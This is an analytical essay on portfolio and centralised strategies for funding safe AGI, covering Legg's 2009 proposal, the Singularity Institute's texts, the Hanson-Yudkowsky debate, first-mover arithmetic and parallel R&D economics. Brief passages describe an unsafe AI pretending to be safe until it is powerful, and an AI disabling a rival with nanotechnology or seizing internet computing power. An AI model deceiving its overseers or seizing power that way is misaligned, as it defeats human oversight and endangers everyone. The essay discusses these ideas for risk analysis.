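# Portfolio versus centralised approaches to funding safe artificial general intelligence

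## Two plans for funding safe AGI, and the questions that separate them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It could do research, run a company or write software, including its own successor, so a great deal depends on what it tries to achieve. Alignment is the work of giving an AI system aims that people would endorse and keeping those aims in place as it grows more capable. In the 2000s, people who worried about this mostly spoke of "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term for superintelligent agents that reliably implement human values, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

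Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a very capable system could endanger people through indifference, without malice, because people need scarce resources to survive and the system might have other uses for those resources. They also expect the danger to be hard to see in advance. Many designs could look safe while weak and turn deadly once strong, and an unsafe system might imitate a safe one until it had enough power to stop pretending.

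A funder who accepts this faces risks whether or not they fund a project. If the funder pays for nothing, other people will keep trying to build AGI, perhaps with less care. If the funder pays for a project, an outside developer (anyone building AGI whom the funder neither pays nor controls) may still build an unsafe system first, or the funded project may finish first and its own system may turn out to be unsafe. Caution makes the project's system safer, but it also takes time, which makes it more likely that an outside developer will finish first.

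By 2009 there were at least two plans for funding safe AGI. Under the portfolio plan, one parent organisation funds several AGI teams, drops those that stall, and starts working seriously on safety when one of them makes progress. Under the centralised plan, one coordinated effort works on one design and must show that the design is safe before building it. Shane Legg argued for the portfolio plan and attributed the centralised plan to the Singularity Institute.

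### Legg's post of August 2009

Legg was a machine-learning researcher when he published "Funding safe AGI" on his blog, the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. A member of the forum LessWrong reposted the central passage in 2021. Legg begins that passage with his impression, as an outsider, of the Singularity Institute's position. He understood the Institute to believe that AGI was so dangerous to design and build that only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system had any hope of ending safely.

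He objects that this means "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and that it will almost certainly fail. The first problem is that a funder who backs only one approach has nothing left if it turns out to be a dead end. The second is that a team that must prove its design correct has to turn down ideas that rival teams can pursue freely. These problems need different solutions, because adding a dozen teams wouldn't loosen the constraint if they all had to meet the same proof requirement, and freeing a single team from that requirement would still leave the funder without alternatives.

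Legg proposes to deal with both at once through a parent organisation that works as "a kind of AGI VC company". A venture capital (VC) firm buys stakes in many young companies, expects most of them to fail, and makes its money from the few that succeed. The parent organisation would start by backing several promising teams. It would drop those that failed to make progress and take on new teams with new ideas. Meanwhile, somebody would develop general ideas about AGI safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its emerging design as safe as possible.

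Under a "provably correct" standard, builders must stop if they have no proof. Under Legg's standard, "as safe as possible", they must make whichever design is winning as safe as anyone can, but the passage doesn't say what to do if the result is still not very safe. Perhaps he would have said that the parent should then hold the system back, as a safety-minded parent naturally might, but the plan as he stated it doesn't include this.

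Legg also does not say how many teams to fund, how to test for serious progress, or what a dropped team does next. An ordinary venture capital firm that stops funding a company usually cannot prevent the company's staff from taking their ideas to another investor.

Legg thought time was limited. On 31 October 2009 he spoke about machine superintelligence to an audience of 50 at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reports that the last of his 43 slides had the same title and offered a vision of that period. At the end of 2011 Legg forecast human-level AGI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. Someone who expects AGI in fifteen or twenty years has good reason to be impatient with a programme that begins with mathematics and leaves building for later. But an opponent could answer that the short timeline is the reason to start on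 safety now.

### What the Singularity Institute itself had written

Legg's account was second-hand, so it needs checking against the Institute's texts. He could have read those from before August 2009, but later ones can only show whether his impression proved accurate.

The fullest statement of the Institute's strategy is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It opens with the danger that people conclude too early that they understand AI. Yudkowsky's model of good practice is civil engineering. He points out that engineers cannot tell whether any arbitrary structure will carry 30 tons, but they do not have to, because they can choose to build a bridge that they know will. He fears that AI researchers will pile up algorithms that work, without understanding why, and vaguely expect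 the result to be friendly.

In section 10 he sorts strategies for reducing the risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy can be carried out by a single concentrated effort. A majoritarian strategy needs most of the relevant people to behave well, but still works if a few do not. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. He thinks local strategies are usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

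Which kind of strategy can work depends on the technology, and nobody gets to vote on that. Yudkowsky goes through the possibilities:

- Suppose a badly built AI can do damage but not global damage. Then a majoritarian strategy may do. Researchers copy each other's successes, legislators require them to publish their safety methods or penalise them for harm, and it is enough that most AIs are Friendly.
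- Suppose institutions can reliably tell Friendly systems from unFriendly ones, and can give the Friendly ones power that they can later take back. Then a local strategy works and is fairly easy, provided that somebody can solve the technical problem at all.
- Suppose there is a first-mover effect, meaning that the first system past some threshold settles the outcome for everyone. A local strategy is still possible, but very hard. Somebody has to get Friendly AI right in one place, on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.
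- Suppose one unFriendly AI is enough to ruin everything, whenever it arrives, and Friendly ones cannot prevent it. Only a unanimous strategy would help, and Yudkowsky considers that hopeless. He compares it to dealing from a pack of cards: sooner or later the ace of clubs comes up.

He plans for the first-mover case. He thinks sharp jumps in intelligence are likely, but admits that he has no precise theory and doesn't want to give narrow confidence intervals. His case therefore also rests on what happens if he is wrong. He argues that a plan made for slow-growing AI fails catastrophically if there is a first-mover effect, while someone who prepared for that effect can switch to the majoritarian strategy if the jumps never come, and will have lost little. This is a reasonable argument about robustness, but it assumes that preparing for the hard case loses little in the easier ones. Legg's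 complaint about the constrained horse contradicts that assumption, because a project that finishes tenth by insisting on a correct design has lost a lot by preparing.

Legg's own plan is also a local strategy. One funder sets it up, nobody needs to persuade a legislature, and the rest of the world can carry on as before. The two men agree on the question that organises section 10, but they disagree about how the local effort should work internally.

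Legg's summary accurately describes the Institute's view of the danger, which was that most ways of building a self-improving AI would end badly.

The claim about central coordination is partly right, because the Institute did intend to build a Friendly AI itself. In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky felt obliged to describe his current plans in case he succeeded with the harder parts of the problem, which suggests he expected to be the builder. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), by Wei Dai, who opposed the plan at the time, treats it as a real plan. Another participant in that debate dates the original intention to about 2004, give or take three years. According to a timeline that Dai produced in reply with an AI search tool, Yudkowsky said in a 2011 video that someone has to build a Friendly AI and that "someone" is the Institute. The timeline is weak evidence for his exact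 words, but its content agrees with the other sources.

But an organisation can want to build safe AGI itself without believing that *only* a centrally coordinated effort could succeed. A local strategy needs only one success, which can come from anywhere. The Institute also often encouraged outsiders in its texts. In 2007 it announced on its blog that it had to "boot-strap into existence" a research community for safe self-improving systems; a later forum post, *SIAI’s Short-Term Research Program*, reproduces the announcement. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the Institute was too small to do the needed research itself and hoped to seed several programmes elsewhere. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a talk with the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement". The last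 two statements came after Legg's post, so he could not have considered them.

The Institute also seems to have been slightly less committed to a single approach than Legg described. In 2007 it announced plans for experiments as well as mathematics, and sought money for one research fellow to work on each. The experiments would let MOSES, an evolutionary learning program that Moshe Looks had written for his doctorate, improve its own way of learning. The 2010 paper lists a separate route to safe AI through emulations of individual human brains, but calls Friendly AI the Institute's primary approach. The experiments did not last. In a comment under the forum post, a former visiting fellow recalls hearing that the people by then in charge considered practical experiments too unsafe. If that recollection is right, the Institute moved closer to Legg's description after he had written it.

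Legg goes furthest beyond the texts with "provably correct". Yudkowsky and colleagues said in 2010 that nobody can guarantee what will happen when an AI acts in the world. The Institute hoped for strong guarantees about what the AI is *trying* to do, including after it has rewritten its own code, and it hedged even that with "may be able to". In their example, looking inside Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not establish that it would beat him, but might establish that it was searching for winning positions and not losing ones.

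Like Legg, Ben Goertzel heard something stronger. Goertzel, a former director of research at the Institute and still one of its advisers in 2010, wrote a long dissent, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), in answer to readers who had attacked his own AGI project from the Institute's point of view. In the copy put online by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he describes the "Scary Idea" as the belief that work towards advanced AGI, without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", will very probably end the human race. He adds that people rarely make clear what "provably" means, since a proof applies to the real world only under assumptions. Two well-informed readers, one of them nearly an insider, both thought the Institute meant "provably", so it was at least giving that impression.

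Legg correctly described the order in which the Institute planned to work. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky had already tried to specify the goal architecture of a benevolent AI when there was no general AI to apply it to. In the 2006 chapter he insisted that Friendliness is not a module that can be invented at the last moment and added to a finished design. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) puts theory and tools in a first phase and leaves system design mainly for a second. The theoretical topics include a mathematics of general intelligence, for which the Institute credits important earlier work to Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg. It concedes that nobody had yet connected this work with practical AGI designs. Legg therefore knew the theoretical approach well when he chose to put the money elsewhere.

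### Four questions in place of two labels

"Portfolio" and "centralised" each bundle together answers to several questions. It helps to take them apart:

1. How many technical designs does the effort try?
2. How many teams work on them?
3. Who can stop a release?
4. Does the main safety work come before the design or after it?

If each question had only two possible answers, there would be sixteen combinations, and the two plans of 2009 would be two of them.

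The number of designs a funder backs is separate from the number of teams, because one large team can try several designs and several teams can work on the same one. Extra teams on the same design protect the funder against bad management or bad luck, but not against a design that cannot work. The risk of an unworkable design was half of Legg's complaint.

Once a system exists, the builders can stop its release under the Institute's plan, while under Legg's plan the parent presumably can, if its contracts give it that right. Each plan gives one party this decision for the work it funds, so "centralised" is a poor name for the difference between them. Neither plan gives the funder any control over outside developers.

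People have disagreed most sharply about whether safety work should come before AGI design. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AGI project thirty years later, just before disaster, with a set of results that would make its AI safe. Karnofsky had argued nearly the opposite two years earlier, in an exchange with the technology investor Jaan Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) published. He thought there was a good chance that researchers would develop new tools for thinking about intelligence and AGI design before anyone had AGI, and that those tools would make safety work done with the tools of 2011 irrelevant. They could both be right. If early work is largely wasted and late work comes too late, a funder has to look for something in between, and Legg's background research is a modest attempt at that.

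The table sets out five cases. The last is hypothetical.

| Case | Designs tried | Teams | Who can stop a release | When the main safety work comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's plan | Several, changing as teams come and go | Several | The parent, if it holds the rights | After one design advances; general ideas earlier |
| The Institute's plan | One main approach | One is enough | The builders themselves | Before the design |
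| Today's open market of laboratories | Many variants, mostly of large neural networks | Many | Each company for its own system, within the law | Alongside the design and after it |
| The wartime atomic bomb project | Several technical routes | Many | One government authority | Hard to compare: the product was a weapon |
| A national AGI project with competing internal teams | As many as the authority pays for | Several | One government authority | Either order; the authority can choose |

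A single authority ran the bomb project and paid for several technical routes at the same time, so central control does not require betting on one design. The open market suggests that a lack of central control does not guarantee variety either, since most laboratories have converged on large neural networks even though no single body controls them.

Legg's "one horse" objection is to trying only one design, so someone could accept it fully and still want a single authority to have the final say on release. Similarly, a person who fears that one of several laboratories will release something dangerous has a reason to give one authority control over release, but that fear doesn't settle how many designs the authority should fund. Current debates also confuse the question of how many designs to fund with the question of who controls release. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, reports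 that some people want a single "Manhattan project" to prevent a race between companies, while others want to open-source everything so that no one company ends up in charge. The first group presumably wants the Manhattan Project's single authority, though that project also pursued several routes in parallel.

A post about the AI start-up Vicarious shows why the question of release matters. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* imagines that a $15 million investment in the company by Good Ventures and Founders Fund sets off $450 million of similar AGI projects over ten years. A third of the money would pay for basic research on capabilities, buying about 1,500 person-years at an implied $100,000 each, and any project that could show something like progress would easily attract more. The post counts this among the worst cases. Yet it looks a lot like Legg's scheme, with many teams funded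 by investors and given more money if they make progress, except that no parent oversees them. How much protection Legg's parent adds therefore depends on whether it can really say no to a team that is winning.

The four answers are not completely independent. A funder who demands guarantees in advance must rule out some designs. Yudkowsky considered evolutionary programming unsuited to Friendly AI because it does not exactly preserve the goal its programmers aim at, and he complained that neural networks are opaque. A funder who agreed with him would have had few approaches to choose from. The portfolio plan, by contrast, gives teams a reason to leave safety until later, because the parent decides which teams to keep by their progress. These are only tendencies, though. A parent could fund several teams and require safety work from all of them from the first day.

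### What AGI researchers thought in 2009

A small survey from the same year provides limited evidence of how people in the field viewed the question of who should build AGI. Baum and colleagues questioned 21 attendees of AGI-09, a research conference on AGI, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked in independent AI organisations or companies, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

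The researchers asked 21 conference attendees for the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a private company seeking profit. The answers showed no consensus, but so small a sample is only weak evidence about opinion in the field, and AI Impacts warns that attendees of such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will come. The three options also differ in several ways at once. A military project has a chain of command that can halt a release, while nobody can take back code that an open-source project has released, but the two also differ in motive and secrecy. A respondent who feared the military more might have had any of these differences in mind. The researchers did not ask about a portfolio under a safety-minded parent,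 or about a single project required to prove its design safe.

The median respondent to the survey gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. When the researchers asked participants to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, the predictions moved by only a few years, though this figure is rough because a typing error led some of them to read $1 billion. If the participants were right, a funder in 2009 could have done little to bring AGI forward under either plan, and would have had more influence over which project came first than over when AGI arrived.

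A strong majority of the researchers expected the critical contribution to come from "integrative designs", which combine several approaches, rather than from a narrower technique such as neural networks. The leading systems of 2026 rest mainly on large neural networks, though with many other components around them, so the majority's prediction looks wrong. A funder who had asked these researchers to choose a single approach would probably not have backed neural networks. Following Yudkowsky's chapter would have led to no better a choice, because it treats the opacity of neural networks as a reason to look elsewhere.

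## What it is worth to be first

Legg and the Singularity Institute both wanted to pay people to build AGI. A funder could instead pay only for safety research and leave the building to others, so anyone who funds building AGI needs a reason to think it matters whose system comes first. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky's reason with him on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008 and found it unconvincing.

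### Yudkowsky's first-mover effect

Coming first is often an advantage without being decisive. Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, in which the first system past some threshold settles the outcome for everyone, is stronger than that. In his chapter, as Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published it in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he says that it needs two assumptions:

- If the first AI past the threshold is unFriendly, it can wipe out the human species.
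- If the first AI past the threshold is Friendly, it can stop a hostile AI from coming into existence or from doing harm, or find some other way to keep people safe.

A funder who wants to build a Friendly AI needs the second assumption, which is easy to overlook. Without it, a Friendly AI that comes first would not protect anyone from an unFriendly one that comes a year later, and the funding would have gained only that year.

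Yudkowsky gives three examples of a first-mover effect, each with a different threshold. In one, an AI becomes able to improve itself and reaches superintelligence within weeks, while rival projects are so few that none gets there in time. In another, two AIs are almost equally advanced. One solves protein folding three days before its rival, gets nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) six hours before it, and uses it to disable the rival's research. In the last, the first AI to take over the computing power of the internet stops the others from using it. So a first-mover effect doesn't require a long lead, and even six hours could be enough if the leader can use them to stop everyone else.

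He expects sharp jumps partly because of human evolution. Natural selection pushed on the genome at a roughly steady rate, he argues, yet hominids made a sudden leap in what their intelligence could achieve, and chimpanzees, only slightly behind, got none of the technology. He also borrows the idea of criticality from nuclear physics. The process of self-improvement dies out if each improvement an AI makes to itself triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, but keeps going if each triggers 1.0006.

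With the first of those two numbers, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in total (1 divided by 0.0006) before the process stops. With the second, there is no limit, but growth may still be slow, because the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. If a round takes a day, doubling takes more than three years, which gives rivals plenty of time to catch up. If a round takes a minute, doubling takes less than a day. This kind of first-mover effect therefore requires both passing the threshold and having rounds that are short compared with the leader's head start.

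A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), found some of the chapter's claims about the speed of a takeover implausible but thought they mattered little. The argument needs only an important first-mover advantage, which in the reviewer's opinion depends weakly on speed. This seems right for the internet example, where the first AI wins by keeping a resource from everyone else, but wrong for self-improvement, where a slow process gives the second project time to pass the same threshold.

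### Hanson's doubts

Hanson imagined a business plan for a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It will spend millions on improving them, keep the main results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange that followed. Hanson accepts that tools sometimes improve one another in a burst, but he thinks these bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

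The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of any of them. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubts that the project failed because the team lacked a few insights. He says most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use them. If AI is like this, a single team cannot get far ahead by working in secret, because secrecy cuts it off from most of the people whose insights it needs.

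Engelbart's tools helped people write, edit and communicate, but people still did the inventing, with the same brains as before. An AI that designs a better AI would improve the inventor. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his 2008 reply. He put most weight on what he called "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work, and he thought it explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build on past wins more than human teams with tools do.

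He also listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Some of them bear on the two funding plans:

- When information leaks, or competitors share standards, they copy whoever is best and the gap narrows. Hanson thinks that leakier information is the main reason why farming and industry left so many survivors, whereas the first form of life eliminated every other.
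- When quality depends on a few crucial choices, the gap widens. When it depends on many small ones, the gap narrows.
- With more competitors, the best is further above the average but less far above the second best.
- Firms that own large shares in one another mind less if another firm wins, and they also share more information.

The parent in Legg's plan would hold stakes in all of its teams, so the teams would presumably share a good deal and stay close together in progress. This would not increase their lead over outside developers and might even reduce it, since every additional team that knows a secret could leak it. The Institute's single team would leak less, but it would be betting that a small group can find the important ideas without a large community around it, which Hanson considered the worst bet.

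Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. They debated whether, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world (Hanson, 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Yudkowsky and colleagues trace the term "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would leave human intelligence far behind. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave this result little weight because he thinks contrarians usually win such votes.

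Two years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the dispute as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. This was progress because it replaced an argument over which historical analogy to use with a quantity that researchers could try to measure. But in 2013 no AI could do useful AI research, so there was no system to measure it on.

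### The arithmetic of being first

Suppose that Yudkowsky is right and the first system settles the outcome. Let q be the chance that the funded effort is first, s the chance that its system is safe, and r the chance that an outside developer's first system is safe. There are two ways to get a safe outcome. Either the funded effort is first and its system is safe, or an outside developer is first and that system is safe. Adding the two gives the overall chance of a safe outcome, V:

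V = qs + (1 − q)r = r + q(s − r)

The second form is more useful because it separates what a funder gets by staying out, r, from what building adds, q(s − r). Building adds nothing if the team has no chance of finishing first, even if its design is flawless, or if the team is only as safe as the outsiders. A team less safe than the outsiders does harm, and the faster it is, the more harm it does.

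The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, outside developers have a 30% chance of building a safe first system, the centralised plan is very safe but slow, and the portfolio plan is four times as likely to be first but only moderately safe.

| Case | r | q | s | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder does nothing | 0.30 | 0 | – | 0.30 |
| Centralised plan | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.3325 |
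| Portfolio plan | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Portfolio plan that intensifies the race | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shared safety research, no building | 0.34 | 0 | – | 0.34 |

The portfolio beats the centralised plan by less than one percentage point, and I don't expect anyone's real estimates to be accurate enough to detect that difference.

Small changes in these numbers reverse the ranking. With everything else fixed, the portfolio ranks higher only if the chance that its own system is safe is above about 0.46. The centralised plan would equal the portfolio if its chance of being first rose from 0.05 to just over 0.06.

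Which plan is better also depends on r, and the centralised plan would win if r were above 0.35. When outsiders' systems are nearly as safe as the one built by the portfolio's winning team, the portfolio gains little by overtaking outsiders. The centralised plan's system is 95% likely to be safe, so it would still be a big improvement on what outsiders would build.

The comparison so far assumes that r stays the same whatever the funder does, which is unlikely. If the portfolio's spending alarms outside developers and they hurry, r might fall to 0.25. V would then be 0.30, which is worse than the centralised plan and no better than doing nothing. Even a fall in r from 0.30 to 0.29 would put the portfolio slightly behind the centralised plan, assuming that the centralised plan alarms nobody.

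A funder can also raise r. A funder who builds nothing, but raises r from 0.30 to 0.34 by paying for safety research that any developer can use, does exactly as much good as the portfolio without having to be first. Raising r is this effective because outside developers will probably be first under either plan. Each percentage point added to r raises V by 0.8 points under the portfolio and by 0.95 points under the centralised plan. If the centralised project published its results and they raised r by one point, to 0.31, it would overtake the portfolio. That is a modest requirement, provided that outside developers can apply theory the project worked out for a very different kind of design.

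### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that one system decides everything. If Hanson is right, several powerful systems will exist together, and the outcome will depend on how many of them have to be safe. With three systems, each independently having a 0.30 chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome is about 0.66 if one safe system is enough to protect people from the rest, about 0.22 if a majority must be safe, and about 0.03 if all three must be. These correspond to the cases that Yudkowsky distinguished in 2006, and the same level of care gives very different results in them. In reality the systems wouldn't be independent, because developers copy each other's methods and therefore each other's mistakes, which would bring the three figures closer together.

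Time does not appear in the formula either. A portfolio that brings AGI forward by five years leaves five fewer years for safety research, and V reflects this only if someone lowers r and s. Delay could also do harm. Yudkowsky warns in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic that better hardware makes it easier to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, but does nothing to make the AI Friendly. Whether a funder should want delay depends on whether safety knowledge grows faster than brute force gets easier. Yudkowsky also thought that a single funder could speed up a good technology but could hardly slow down a bad one, because slowing it down requires most of the people involved to cooperate.

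A system that is safe in the sense of doing what its owners want can still be misused, because its owners may want to rule everyone else. Yudkowsky's term "Friendly" excludes much of this misuse by definition, because it describes a system's final values and behaviour, and a system that bullies people for its owner would not qualify. A funder who means something weaker by "safe" should multiply s by the chance that whoever controls the funded system uses it well, and r by the corresponding chance for outsiders. If the two chances are equal, V shrinks but the order of the plans stays the same. A funder who trusts their own people more than outsiders will find both plans more attractive, but that trust may be misplaced, since most people who seek power presumably trust themselves too.

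### How long leaders stay ahead

Today's AI companies provide some evidence on whether one developer is likely to pull far ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), its newsletter of 8 July, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

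The models behind the leader are close too. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. It also found that Chinese models, which have never led, have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023.

This is much closer to what Hanson expected than to a single team pulling far ahead. Some of the changes in the lead may reflect only measurement error. In the table that Epoch AI published with its finding, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0. Both have error ranges of about 158 to 170. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the 0.3-point difference equals about one week of progress.

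The seven-week figure, however, is for individual models. A company may lead for longer than any of its models because it can overtake itself, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro. The index also mainly covers released systems. The same table includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics but gives no score for it. A company that followed the UberTool plan and kept its best system for its own researchers could be further ahead than the index shows.

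A short lead is reassuring only while progress is slow. Suppose that every developer's capability doubles at the same rate and that the leader is seven weeks ahead. If a doubling takes four months, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the runner-up. If a doubling takes one week, the leader is 128 times as capable. These doubling times are invented, but they show why Epoch's data alone cannot settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which also depends on whether AI is about to start speeding up its own development.

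### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Progress has already sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. There may have been another jump since. Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores, gives a top score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But this figure is second-hand, and Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, so comparing it with the 161 from the spring is risky. Globaia leaves open whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

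Faster progress is not necessarily self-sustaining. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. A system must help to build a successor that is better at improving AI, meaning the successor makes a similar advance with less effort or gets further on the same resources, and these gains must continue from each system to the next. Progress can speed up in calendar time without passing this test, because more people work in parallel or share what they know, even as each further improvement takes more effort. The rise from 8 to 15 points a year could be of that kind, since companies were changing their training methods at the time.

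It is also not enough to show that AI does a lot of the work in a laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes help with research from a reliable process in which AI systems generate, test and implement successive improvements with little human direction. An AI that writes most of a company's code might speed up its research only slightly if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding which to run.

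*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct attempt at an answer. It models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%, and the net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. To use invented numbers, suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, which makes the next AI 4% better. The product is 0.4, so the gains shrink from 10% to 4% to 1.6% and soon fade. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last, which is what Yudkowsky calls criticality.

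Cunningham and colleagues put existing data into their model in September 2026. Their "back-of-the-envelope" calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. The estimate could easily change, and they list measurements that AI companies could make and share to improve it. They also allow that AI may get better at the narrow tasks on which laboratories test AI research without improving much at anything else. In that case a company could measure a strong loop and still gain little power over the rest of the world.

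If they are right, being first in 2026 is worth much less than Yudkowsky's argument requires, because rivals will soon catch up with a leader whose gains fade out. But a funder has to care about who is ahead when the loops become strong enough, if they ever do, and nobody knows when that will be. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, acknowledges that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are or how close AI is to them. It says that crossing them might take a model three or four times larger, or an entirely different architecture.

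This uncertainty weakens the case for trying to be first more than it weakens the case for raising r. A high q is worth most if one system decides the outcome. Making outside developers' systems safer helps both in that case and if many systems coexist.

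## Whether backing more teams raises the chance of success

Legg's plan depends on several teams being more likely than one to reach AGI first. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the United States Air Force, studied a similar question in the 1950s. The Air Force was ordering aircraft and missiles that nobody yet knew how to build, and it tried to specify each one completely before development began. The RAND economists thought it should pay for several designs at once and choose between them later.

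Their argument has three premises:

- Nobody knows in advance which design will work.
- Early trials show which designs are promising.
- Those trials are cheap compared with the finished product.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) modelled mathematically when to fund several competing designs at once. He thought parallel work made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. A funder who already knows the best design should build it. If trials reveal little, the funder cannot tell which teams to keep. If a trial costs nearly as much as the finished product, funding five trials to choose one design is very expensive.

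Nelson asked how to get a product that works. Applied to AGI, his reasoning is about how to get a system that works, which may or may not be safe.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Nelson published a version of the study in 1961 with a worked example. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the example and extends it. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of turning out well, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish only one, choosing a good design if there is one.

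With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the Air Force spends an extra $10 million at the start, but the chance of being stuck with a bad design falls from 60% to 36%. The table adds Nelson's figure of $1 million for each month of waiting. The rows for three and four prototypes follow from his assumptions.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
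|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are both cheaper and faster than one, and three are best once delay has a price.

The result depends on the price of a prototype and how much a test flight reveals. Counting delay, the second prototype saves $19.2 million on everything else, so the Air Force should build only one if prototypes cost $20 million each. Nelson also assumed that the flight always shows which type a design is. If it gave the right answer only three times in four, using two prototypes would cost $148.4 million including delay, slightly more than using one. These numbers show why *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* supports parallel work only if it can substantially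 reduce uncertainty at an early stage.

Expensive trials can still be worth paying for if time is short enough. If each month of waiting cost $10 million, the Air Force should build four prototypes even at $20 million each. A funder who believes in a first-mover effect is in this position, because each month of delay gives an outside developer another chance to finish first. Nelson also thought that if time was not very important, more background research should come before any development. The Singularity Institute's order of work is similar, so its disagreement with Legg is partly about how much time there is.

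Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single one. The Air Force could also build one, test it, and start another only if the first is bad. This plan is the cheapest and slowest in the table (last row), so parallel teams mainly save time.

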